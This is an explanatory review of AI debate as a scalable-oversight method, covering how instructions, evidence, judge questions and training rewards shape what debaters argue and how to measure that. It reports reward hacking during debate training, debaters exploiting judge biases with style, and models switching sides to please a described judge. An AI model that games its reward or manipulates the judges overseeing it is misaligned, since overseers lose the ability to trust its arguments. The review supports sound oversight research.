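# Controlling what AI debaters argue: instructions, evidence, judge questions and training rewards

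## How AI debate works and where its content can be influenced

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check alone. Two models argue in front of a judge, usually a human or a weaker model, which picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models this way by rewarding the winner of each debate. They hoped that false answers would lose, because a lie is hard to defend against an equally capable opponent.

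AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to safety in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability widens, and they plan to have AI systems help with it.

Anyone who runs a debate makes choices that can change what the debaters argue. Debate content means the position, claims, evidence, objections and admissions in a debate, not its length or tone. Content control means deliberately changing a particular feature of that content in an intended direction. An experimenter can make the judge more accurate, or make one debater win more often, without controlling content, so claims about accuracy, win rates and content control each need their own evidence.

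### The 2018 proposal

Two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. One network can play both sides, so developers can train it by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs of the time.

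Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line through a large tree of possible arguments rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, and the judge only has to assess the point where that line stops.

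Debate can narrow a large claim to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know how many primes lie below some enormous number *x*. She must also state the count below *x*/2, which splits her claim in two. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about log₂ *x* rounds they are disputing only whether one number is prime, which the judge can test. In the idealised theory, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE (problems solvable with polynomial memory). The same judge, checking a single proposed answer with no opponent, can settle only problems in NP. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical systems to match them.

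With real judges, whether debate works depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only their own).

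That claim is about which strategy wins at equilibrium, when both sides play well, and it leaves the choice of arguments to the debaters. Irving and colleagues do not promise that an overseer could choose a claim for the debaters to make. Dictating arguments might even damage the mechanism, since an overseer who rules out one kind of objection may rule out the refutation that made lying a losing strategy. Real models also only approximate optimal play. Irving and colleagues write that behaviour near the equilibrium depends critically on the judge and the judge's instructions, for instance on how much the judge values a better argument over the exposure of a flaw. The original proposal therefore already includes an indirect way to influence what debaters argue.

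Their one experiment used no language. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a classifier that acted as judge. One agent had to claim the true digit and the other a false one. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. In debate, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance and 74.4% when it did not. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Committing the liar to a position made lying harder, but the agents still chose which pixels to reveal. The experiment measured who won, so it provides no evidence of control over anything in the debate beyond the liar's position.

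### One invented debate

Suppose the text is a science-fiction story about Captain Orlu, who flies a supply ship to a remote colony and leaves without landing. The question is why she leaves. Answer A is that she believes the colonists are dead, and answer B is that she is holding out for a better price. A is correct. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question and the two answers.

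The experimenter first influences the debate by assigning A to Alice and B to Bob, before either has written anything. Each then receives instructions. If these tell the debaters to support every point with a quotation, Bob will look for a line about money, and he finds Orlu telling the colony that her hold stays shut until they double the fee. If the instructions asked him instead to explain the captain's character, he might build a case on greed without quoting anything.

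Alice quotes a later passage, in which the voice on the colony's radio gives the same nine-word answer twice, with the same cough in the middle. She infers that Orlu has been listening to a recording. Alice can argue this only because the experimenter supplied the whole story. If the source text had stopped at the haggling, she would have had a correct answer but no evidence to support it.

Now the judge asks both debaters whether Orlu mentions money again after she hears the cough. The question moves the debate from the captain's motives to the order of events, which neither had raised. Bob answers that Orlu checks the cargo invoice in the last scene. Alice replies that Orlu checks it for the number of colonists, so that she can report how many have died. Without an opponent, Alice would have had no reason to bring up the invoice.

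The last influence is the reward. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) scored each debater by log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. If the judge finishes 80% confident in A, Alice scores about −0.32 and Bob about −2.32. If Alice were a model in training, her better score would make arguments like hers more likely in future. The reward would affect content only through whatever persuaded the judge, and the score would not show whether that was the cough, the invoice or a confident tone.

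How the reward is structured also affects what debaters argue. Irving and colleagues point out that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind gains by taking risks, which may mean making a subtle argument that turns out to be important or making a misleading one. They suggest graded scores as a possible remedy, though these demand more of the judge.

### Variations on the protocol

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time and let it write twice as much as a debater, so that the judge received as much text per round as in a debate. They meant this setup as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's ratings. Since a consultant has no opponent,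 only the judge's questions can draw out information that weakens its case.

In their experiments, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy when people argued, but the two protocols did not differ when GPT-4 argued. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that with AI debaters, human judges reached 88% accuracy in debate and 78% in consultancy. The newest results are more mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, with no gain from consultancy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. All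 of these figures measure judges' accuracy and don't show whether anyone had steered the arguments.

In assigned debate, the experimenter picks each debater's side, while in open debate, each debater picks its own. The 2018 proposal was for open debate, in which both agents could argue for the same answer and neither had to lie. Its own experiment nevertheless used assigned sides, to test whether an honest player beats a liar. Michael et al., Khan et al. and Carro et al. also assign sides, but Kenton et al. (2024) let debaters choose.

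Turn order affects which arguments a debater can answer in each round. With sequential turns, the second speaker can read and answer the first speaker's argument in the same round. With simultaneous turns, both debaters see only the transcript of earlier rounds, so they can't answer each other's arguments until the next round. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that sequential ones can bias the judge towards the second speaker. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous turns for the openings and sequential turns afterwards. In an interactive debate, the judge also writes messages between rounds, which both debaters see.

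In the asymmetric generator and critic format, one model, the generator, proposes an answer, and the other, the critic, attacks it. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer, so it mostly raises objections, and the generator uses its later turns to reply to them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models on feedback from an AI judge, compares turn orders of roughly this kind: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and Alice followed by Bob with a rebuttal from Alice.

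### The hidden passage

Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers give the text to the debaters but not to the judge. The debaters then know more than the judge, though they may reason no better, and this gap in knowledge stands in for a gap in ability.

Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging about 6,300 tokens (words and pieces of words). They kept questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds of access to the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. From each question's four answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often marked as the best distractor. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories are fiction, outside knowledge hardly helps.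 In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Khan and colleagues also recommend the setup because it makes debaters less likely to concede. Models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend something false, but a long story gives them quotations that make the distractor look plausible. Their debates mostly failed to help on general-knowledge tests, where the judge could rely on its own knowledge.

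The hidden-text setup is narrow, but it suits the study of content control because the researcher has the full source and can see which evidence a debater used and which it left out. Carro and colleagues used no hidden text and relied instead on a difference in general capability. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific developments, with weaker models and non-expert people as judges.

### Four things one might want to control

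An overseer may want to control which position each debater takes, because if both argue for the same answer, the judge never hears the case for the other. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful might express one shared view in two wordings, so they required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that matched its side. But whoever assigns the positions also decides which answers are defended, and outside an experiment the truth may be a third answer that no debater has to defend. Julian Michael, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described the choice between two wrong answers as an underexplored problem.

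An overseer who controls the debaters' claims and evidence could make sure the judge sees the decisive passage. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose wrongly and found that the correct debater had used evidence poorly in 67% of them. The danger is that the overseer's selection could also leave out key evidence. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. If an overseer tells both debaters which evidence to present, both could leave out the same evidence, with no opponent to supply it.

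Form covers length, tone, layout and order. Overseers have good reason to regulate it. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep human judges attentive, and Khan and colleagues set strict length limits after finding that AI judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's rebuttals began to include bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob. Such changes can change a verdict without altering any claim, so they do not count as content control.

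The overseer wants truthfulness most, but it is the hardest thing to get by instructing the debaters. In an assigned debate, one side has to defend a false answer, and outside the laboratory the overseer has no ground truth (an independently known correct answer) for checking whether debaters complied. Some of Khan and colleagues' prompts even told the models that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The overseer then has to rely on the opponent and the judge's standards for truth. In his talk, Michael likewise relies on the other debater to expose lies and manipulation, and suggests that judges accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly working in good faith.

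Those standards reflect the judge's own leanings. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe, so that a judge may accept a false opening statement that matches those beliefs, whatever the other debater replies. A debater who knows the judge's beliefs could correct or exploit them. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs before each debate and kept them from the debaters.

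## Choosing a target and measuring whether it was reached

An overseer who wants to control debate content needs a target stated as a rule that lets someone else read each transcript and mark it yes or no. "Make the critic address the decisive step" is too vague, because two readers could disagree about which step is decisive and what counts as addressing it.

### From a wish to a feature

The critic's prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tells Bob to find "the single, outcome-changing error" in Alice's solution to a mathematics problem and to ignore minor issues. To measure whether he does this, an evaluator could count the target as met if Bob names a particular step, the step is wrong, and correcting it would change Alice's final answer. In one published transcript, Alice minimises an expression by giving a sum the lowest value that one of her conditions allows.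 Bob meets the target by replying that at this value her cubic equation has one real root, while her argument needs three positive ones. He would have missed it if he had only complained that the problem never specifies real or complex numbers, unless the answer depended on that.

Someone should mark the decisive step before reading any critique. A coder who reads a fluent critique first may believe that the step it criticizes is decisive. Correct solutions contain no decisive error, so they need a separate feature, such as whether Bob confirms the answer. If the experimenter counted any named step as a success, Bob could score well by inventing errors.

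Simpler rules are easier to apply but also easier to satisfy by accident. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025) had GPT-5-chat decide which of two arguments was less attacking, and suggested phrases such as "my opponent" as a cue for attack. A program could count that phrase perfectly, but a debater can write it without challenging anything, so a higher count might reflect only a change in wording. Evidence is easier to code than attack. In the story of Captain Orlu, a coder only has to check whether Alice quotes the passage with the repeated cough.

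### The difference in rates

The basic measure of content control is the rate of the feature with the intervention minus its rate without it, on the same questions. In a made-up example, an experimenter runs two debates on each of 145 questions, one with an instruction to address the decisive step and one without it.

| | Feature present without instruction | Feature absent without instruction | Total |
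|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature present with instruction | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Feature absent with instruction | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 120 | 145 |

The rate rises from 25/145 (17%) to 80/145 (55%), so the effect is 55/145, or 38 percentage points. Of the 145 questions, 60 gained the feature and 5 lost it, a net gain of 55.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could plausibly explain the imbalance between 60 and 5. If the instruction had no effect, each of the 65 changed results would be equally likely to go in either direction. The statistic is (60 − 5)²/65 = 46.5. Without a real effect, it would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, and 65 tosses of a fair coin would split this unevenly less than once in a trillion tries.

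The statistic is calculated without the 80 questions whose result stayed the same, so it does not measure the size of the effect. If the same 60 and 5 changes had occurred among 1,450 questions, the statistic would still be 46.5, but the effect would be under 4 percentage points. An experimenter should therefore report both the statistic and the size of the effect. Carro and colleagues used the test on 145 moral and opinion questions to check whether describing the judge changed which side a debater chose.

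Using the same questions in both conditions also makes the estimate more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variance of a difference is smaller when the two sets of scores rise and fall together across questions, as they do when some questions are easier than others. In the invented example, the standard error is 4.6 points with pairing and 5.2 without. The gain is small because the two conditions agree only weakly. It can be larger when agreement is stronger and the experimenter averages several answers per question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can then detect differences several times smaller.

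Language models also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A debate experimenter can do the same by running the uninstructed debates twice and coding both batches.

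Running several debates per question reduces the noise, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's with yes-or-no scores and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. With repeats, each question's result in each condition is a fraction instead of a yes or no, so the experimenter should analyse the differences between those fractions instead of using McNemar's test.

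### What winning can show

Most debate experiments report who won, because verdicts are easier to count than arguments. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Experimenters usually have each debater argue both sides and average the results, so that neither gains from being assigned the easier side.

An Elo rating condenses many win rates into one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should beat the second with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). In the simultaneous debates run by Carro and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. The formula gives o3 about a 76% chance of beating Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3 won 80% of their debates. A single rating per debater does not show how particular pairs differ, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls this kind of aggregation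 "necessarily lossy".

Both measures describe success with a particular judge. If Bob wins more often after the experimenter tells him to address the decisive step, he may be finding more real errors or writing more confidently about the same ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed that style can move verdicts. They rewrote one side's arguments in AI-written debates about detective stories to exploit a human bias, for example by adding needless jargon or extra length. Across 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the evidence stayed the same. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical rewrite might have a smaller effect.

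Persuasiveness and rated quality can move in opposite directions. Carro and colleagues found that models won more often when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand, yet GPT-5-chat rated their arguments for the opposite positions as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If those ratings are right, an experimenter who looked only at wins would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the use of evidence.

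Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, is also a poor guide to how a protocol affects debaters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would have been equally accurate without checking any answers.

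They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. This is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer when an agent argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer when an agent argues for that. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the agent gains by arguing for the truth. This better measures the incentive to take the true position, but the experimenter still has to read the transcripts to learn which claims and evidence the agent used.

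During self-play, Alice and Bob learn together, so their win rates can stay level while both change what they argue. Cross-play can reveal such changes by matching debaters from different checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* matched each checkpoint against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until roughly 40% of the way through training, while Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25%. A later Bob might win because he has learned to find real errors or because he bluffs better. To tell these apart, an experimenter could give an earlier and a later Bob the same solutions and compare how often each addresses the decisive step.

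### When approval rises and judgement fails

A judge that decides whether Alice's answer is correct can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both with the judge's successes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. In this invented example, Alice gives 100 answers at each of two points in training, and 70 of the 100 are correct each time.

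| | Before training | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 20 | 28 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 5 |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 67% |
| MCC | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The judge's approvals rise from 80 to 93, but Alice is not right more often. Before training, the judge accepts 86% of her correct answers and 67% of her wrong ones. Afterward it accepts 93% of each, so its approval no longer indicates whether she is right. Accuracy falls by only three points because 70% of her answers are correct, so a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time.

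*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses MCC rather than accuracy partly for this reason, and treats a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking. MCC also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject correct answers. But a fall in MCC doesn't show which arguments fooled the judge, and the content of the arguments can change a lot while MCC stays stable.

### What else could explain the change

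In sequential debates, the second speaker may write more rebuttals whatever its instructions, and it also tends to win. Carro and colleagues ran 290 sequential debates for each pair of models, so an unbiased judge should have picked the second speaker about 145 times per pair. In five of the six pairings, the actual judge picked the second speaker far more often than that. In simultaneous debates, the experimenter can correct for order by showing the judge the same arguments in both orders. In sequential debates, the second speech replies to the first, so the experimenter has to run a new debate with the other side opening.

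Longer critiques can raise the rate of a feature by luck, since a critique that attacks five steps is more likely to hit the decisive one. Setting the same word limit in both conditions reduces this problem, but a tight limit can also lower the rate, because the critic may not have enough words to explain a subtle error.

The judge's own knowledge matters most when an experimenter relies on verdicts. Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge with a belief bias. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, a single AI judge chose the same position in about 78% of repeated consultancies on a question and in 84 to 86% of repeated debates, even as the models arguing changed. They attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs, though some positions may simply be easier to defend. Asking the judge for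 an answer before the debate helps separate these explanations. If the judge asks questions, its knowledge can also change what the debaters argue, since an informed judge may lead them to the decisive step without instruction from the experimenter.

Coders have biases too, and experimenters often use a language model as the coder. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human raters on 631 debate speeches, each scored by 15 people. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. If a coder is equally harsh in both conditions, the harshness cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one rate from the other, but a bias remains if the intervention makes the text sound more artificial and the coder penalises that.

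People should therefore also code a sample of transcripts, without knowing the condition or the verdict. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when a feature is rare. If two coders each mark it absent in 80% of transcripts, they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

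Correlated samples make results look more certain than they are. Ten debates on one question, or ten questions about one story, contain less information than ten unrelated debates. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for this grouping raised Miller's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that it counted several attempts at a question as independent, which made its comparison of peak accuracy overconfident. Researchers can correct for this by averaging within each question, or by resampling whole questions or stories when estimating the error. McNemar's test in its simple form also assumes independent questions, so it would overstate the evidence if the 145 questions came from only 30 stories.

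### A minimal design

A small experiment can separate the effects of instructions, evidence, judge questions and training rewards if it changes one at a time from a shared baseline. The experimenter fixes the debate questions, models, word limit and speaking order, then runs the baseline twice to measure ordinary variation. In the next condition, the experimenter instructs Bob to address the decisive step. In another, the experimenter replaces that instruction with an extra piece of evidence for Bob, and in a further condition, the judge asks both debaters which step matters most. To test a training reward, the experimenter compares Bob before and after training, with the baseline prompt and evidence both times.

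Liu and colleagues offer a useful model for changing one feature of a debate while keeping the rest fixed. They wrote a content plan for what each debater should argue and with which evidence, and a separate style plan for the wording. They then regenerated only the manipulated side's turns, and applied each change to the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others. Style and content were still not fully separate, because the anchoring condition moved information to a different place in the argument and the verbosity condition added a supporting reason. An experimenter studying content would do the reverse, varying the content plan while keeping the style plan fixed.

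Keeping the opponent's turns unchanged isolates the effect of the intervention, but the opponent may then be answering an argument the debater no longer makes. A second run in which both sides respond freely would show whether the feature persists in a real exchange.

Before generating any debates, the experimenter should record the feature, the coding rule, the comparisons and the number of questions. Liu and colleagues preregistered their study and found a clear effect across all four styles together, but no single style reached statistical significance because far fewer participants had seen each one. Testing each method of control separately can cause the same problem. If an instruction added the feature on 20% of questions and removed it on 10%, an experiment with 145 questions would detect the net 10-point increase only about 60% of the time.

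## Telling debaters what to argue and who is judging

The easiest way to change a debate is to rewrite the debaters' prompts. An experimenter can name the side each model must defend, tell it what counts as success, ask for a certain kind of argument, or describe the judge it has to persuade. The models' weights stay the same, so any difference between two sets of debates on the same questions comes from the prompt or from chance.

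### Assigning a side or leaving it open

A few lines of instructions are enough to assign a debater a side. In their 2025 experiments on moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues told each debater its own stance and its opponent's, asked it to stay consistent, and added, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance." Models do not always keep to an assigned side. In *Arguing for the Truth?*, a small course project, Mester had two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, debate questions from two standard tests. The debaters sometimes challenged their own positions in favour of ethics or scientific accuracy.

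In 2024, getting a model to hold a stance was still a research problem of its own. In *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that models asked to support a controversial position often wrote something neutral or inconsistent. Their method, DEBATunE, had two models argue opposite sides of a topic for several rounds, each improving its statement in reply to the other. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a model on those statements to argue for whichever stance the user requested. They collected 710 controversial topics, and GPT-4 rated the tuned models as better at supporting the requested stance, even on topics they had not seen in training. The debates only produced training text, and no judge picked a winner.

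The models in the 2025 experiments had no such training, but they still defended stances they did not favour. The debater role itself may be part of the reason. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) gave models questions on which people have no consensus. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but took a stance much more often as debaters or judges. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of assigning a side should therefore compare debaters who have an assigned side with debaters without one, not with ordinary chatbot answers.

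Letting a model choose its side avoids forcing it to defend something false, but the experimenter then can't guarantee that anyone will attack the answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) tests a design in which one model proposes a solution and a critic reasons about it before choosing whether to agree or disagree. In their 2024 open debates, Kenton and colleagues also let a debater choose its answer, showing it only the question. Carro and colleagues compromised in their sequential debates by letting one model choose a side and making the other model take the remaining one. The judge always heard both sides, and the experimenters could still see which side the first model preferred.

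### Giving the debaters a goal

The clearest tests of stated goals come from discussions without a judge. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. Pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or answer that the post lacked information. Each model gave a verdict with an explanation, and if the two disagreed, they continued for up to four rounds. Because the models were trying to settle a question together, the results show how arguing models respond to prompts, but not how they would behave when competing for a judge's approval.

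The standard prompt made the correct verdict the "number one priority" and told models not to switch to an incorrect verdict just to agree. When the experimenters deleted this passage, the models changed their verdicts about as often as before. Two replacement goals had more effect. A balanced prompt made agreement as important as correctness, and an adversarial prompt made convincing the opponent the priority. These are the shares of dilemmas on which each pair failed to agree within four rounds:

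| Pair | Standard goal | Balanced goal | Adversarial goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

Under the adversarial goal, models changed their verdicts less often and all three pairs disagreed more. Under the balanced goal, all three models changed their verdicts more often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's figures show that agreement also rose in two of the three pairs, including by ten percentage points between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, although they write that it did not rise.

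A change of verdict is a concession, so these goals did alter content in the intended direction. But the models conceded at very different rates under the standard goal. GPT-4.1 abandoned its first verdict in only 6 of 1,000 dilemmas against Gemini, while Gemini abandoned its own in 412. The balanced prompt affected GPT-4.1 more than the other two models, but GPT-4.1 still conceded much less often than they did. An experimenter who needs a debater that admits good points may do better by choosing a different model than by rewriting the goal.

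How a task is framed can also change a model's position before a discussion begins. Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when judging alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous discussion, when it had not yet read anything from its partner. Its verdicts in the two settings matched in only 54% of dilemmas, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. Three repeats of the solitary test gave nearly identical totals, so random variation can't account for Gemini's shift. But the solitary prompt also asked for a shorter explanation in a different format, which may explain part of the shift.

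### Prescribing a value or a line of argument

An instruction can also specify what the arguments should appeal to. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, then measured how many messages invoked that value. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each message with up to five values from a list of 48.

| Model and partner | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Rise in percentage points |
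|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 40.3% | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% | 49.2% | 23.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.3% | 37.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0% | 39.6% | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4% | 47.7% | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 43.3% | 12.2 |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe the effect as an increase of 20 to 40%, but their percentages run from 23% to 49%. They divided each rise by the rate *after* the instruction. Dividing by the original rate, as is usual, gives increases of 29% to 95%. Every model wrote at least one message on each of the 1,000 dilemmas, so even the smallest rise is about four times its standard error, although they ran each condition only once.

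The instruction gave some control over content, but that control was far from complete, because every model still invoked empathy in fewer than half of its messages. The number of rounds and the rate of changed verdicts stayed largely the same. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that the models' relative behaviour persisted. This is true of how readily they changed their verdicts but not of how often they invoked empathy, since GPT-4.1 did so less often than either partner before the instruction and more often than either after it.

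The coding leaves some doubt about how much the debaters' arguments changed. One of the researchers labelled 100 messages by hand, and the average overlap with Gemini's labels was 0.53 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two sets share by the number of distinct labels across both. Two sets of five labels score 0.43 if they share three and 0.67 if they share four, so the coders typically agreed on three or four labels out of five. They would also have given the same label to a message that reasons from the other person's feelings and to one that adds a sympathetic sentence to an argument about property. Since the debates ran much as before, some of the rise may come from added sentences of this sort. A coder could test this by deleting the empathetic sentences from each message and checking whether the remaining argument still supports the verdict.

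Experimenters can also shape arguments indirectly by giving the debater a character. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied debaters' age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality across 131 dilemmas about relationships. These descriptions affected both the models' first moral stances and the debates' outcomes. Assigning a character is therefore an imprecise way to prescribe a line of argument, because it can also change which side the debater takes. To keep the side fixed, an experimenter has to assign it separately or set a rule like the one used by Carro and colleagues (2026), which kept each debater to one general line of reasoning.

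### Describing the judge

A debater can infer from a description of the judge which arguments might persuade, even without being told what to argue. In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested whether such a description is enough to change the side a model chooses. They first needed to know which side each model would take without a judge to persuade.

They collected 300 questions without an agreed answer: 50 moral scenarios from cognitive science papers, 200 from a set of moral choices, and 50 contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, the model is a scientist whose work the military will probably use for mass destruction, and it must decide whether to continue. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, requiring a clear stance in at most 50 words, and recorded each model's most common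 answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

The models' answers to these questions hardly varied. Carro and colleagues measured consistency by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of repeated answers that fall into each category. The three categories are the two stances and a refusal, so entropy ranges from 0 for identical answers to ln 3, about 1.10, for an even three-way split. One dissenting answer in six gives 0.45. GPT-4o's average was 0.0124. The average would be the same if about four of the 145 questions each had one dissenting answer in six and the rest had none. The other models' averages were between 0.0106 and 0.0207.

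Carro and colleagues call these stable answers "prior beliefs", but concede that their method of measuring beliefs is fairly weak. They measured consistent answers to questions that forbid neutrality, and a model could give such answers from a habit learned in training, without anything like conviction. The filter also removed the questions that models answered least consistently, so the remaining answers should have been hard to change.

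For each question, they then wrote by hand a judge persona likely to hold the opposite view to the model's. For instance, if a model had put duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and win, and asked which stance it chose to defend. In the comparison condition, they gave the model the same goal and question but did not describe the judge.

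All four models rarely departed from their earlier answers unless they were given a persona for the judge. They then did so frequently, and tended to prefer the side that suited the judge. The effect was significant in both debate and consultancy (McNemar's test, *p* < 0.0001). If Carro and colleagues tested each model separately, a *p*-value this low requires a net shift of at least 15 of the 145 questions, or about 10 percentage points.

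Both versions of the prompt included the instruction to win, so that instruction alone cannot explain the shift. The goal of winning changed the models' choices only when they also had information about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would contradict them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. That may be too harsh, because the models were prompted to win, not to give their opinion. A lawyer who could pick either side of a case and wanted only to win would also pick the side the jury favoured. The choice of side is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's view has changed. Under either interpretation, an overseer who lets both debaters choose sides freely and know what the judge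 thinks gives both a reason to argue for what the judge already believes.

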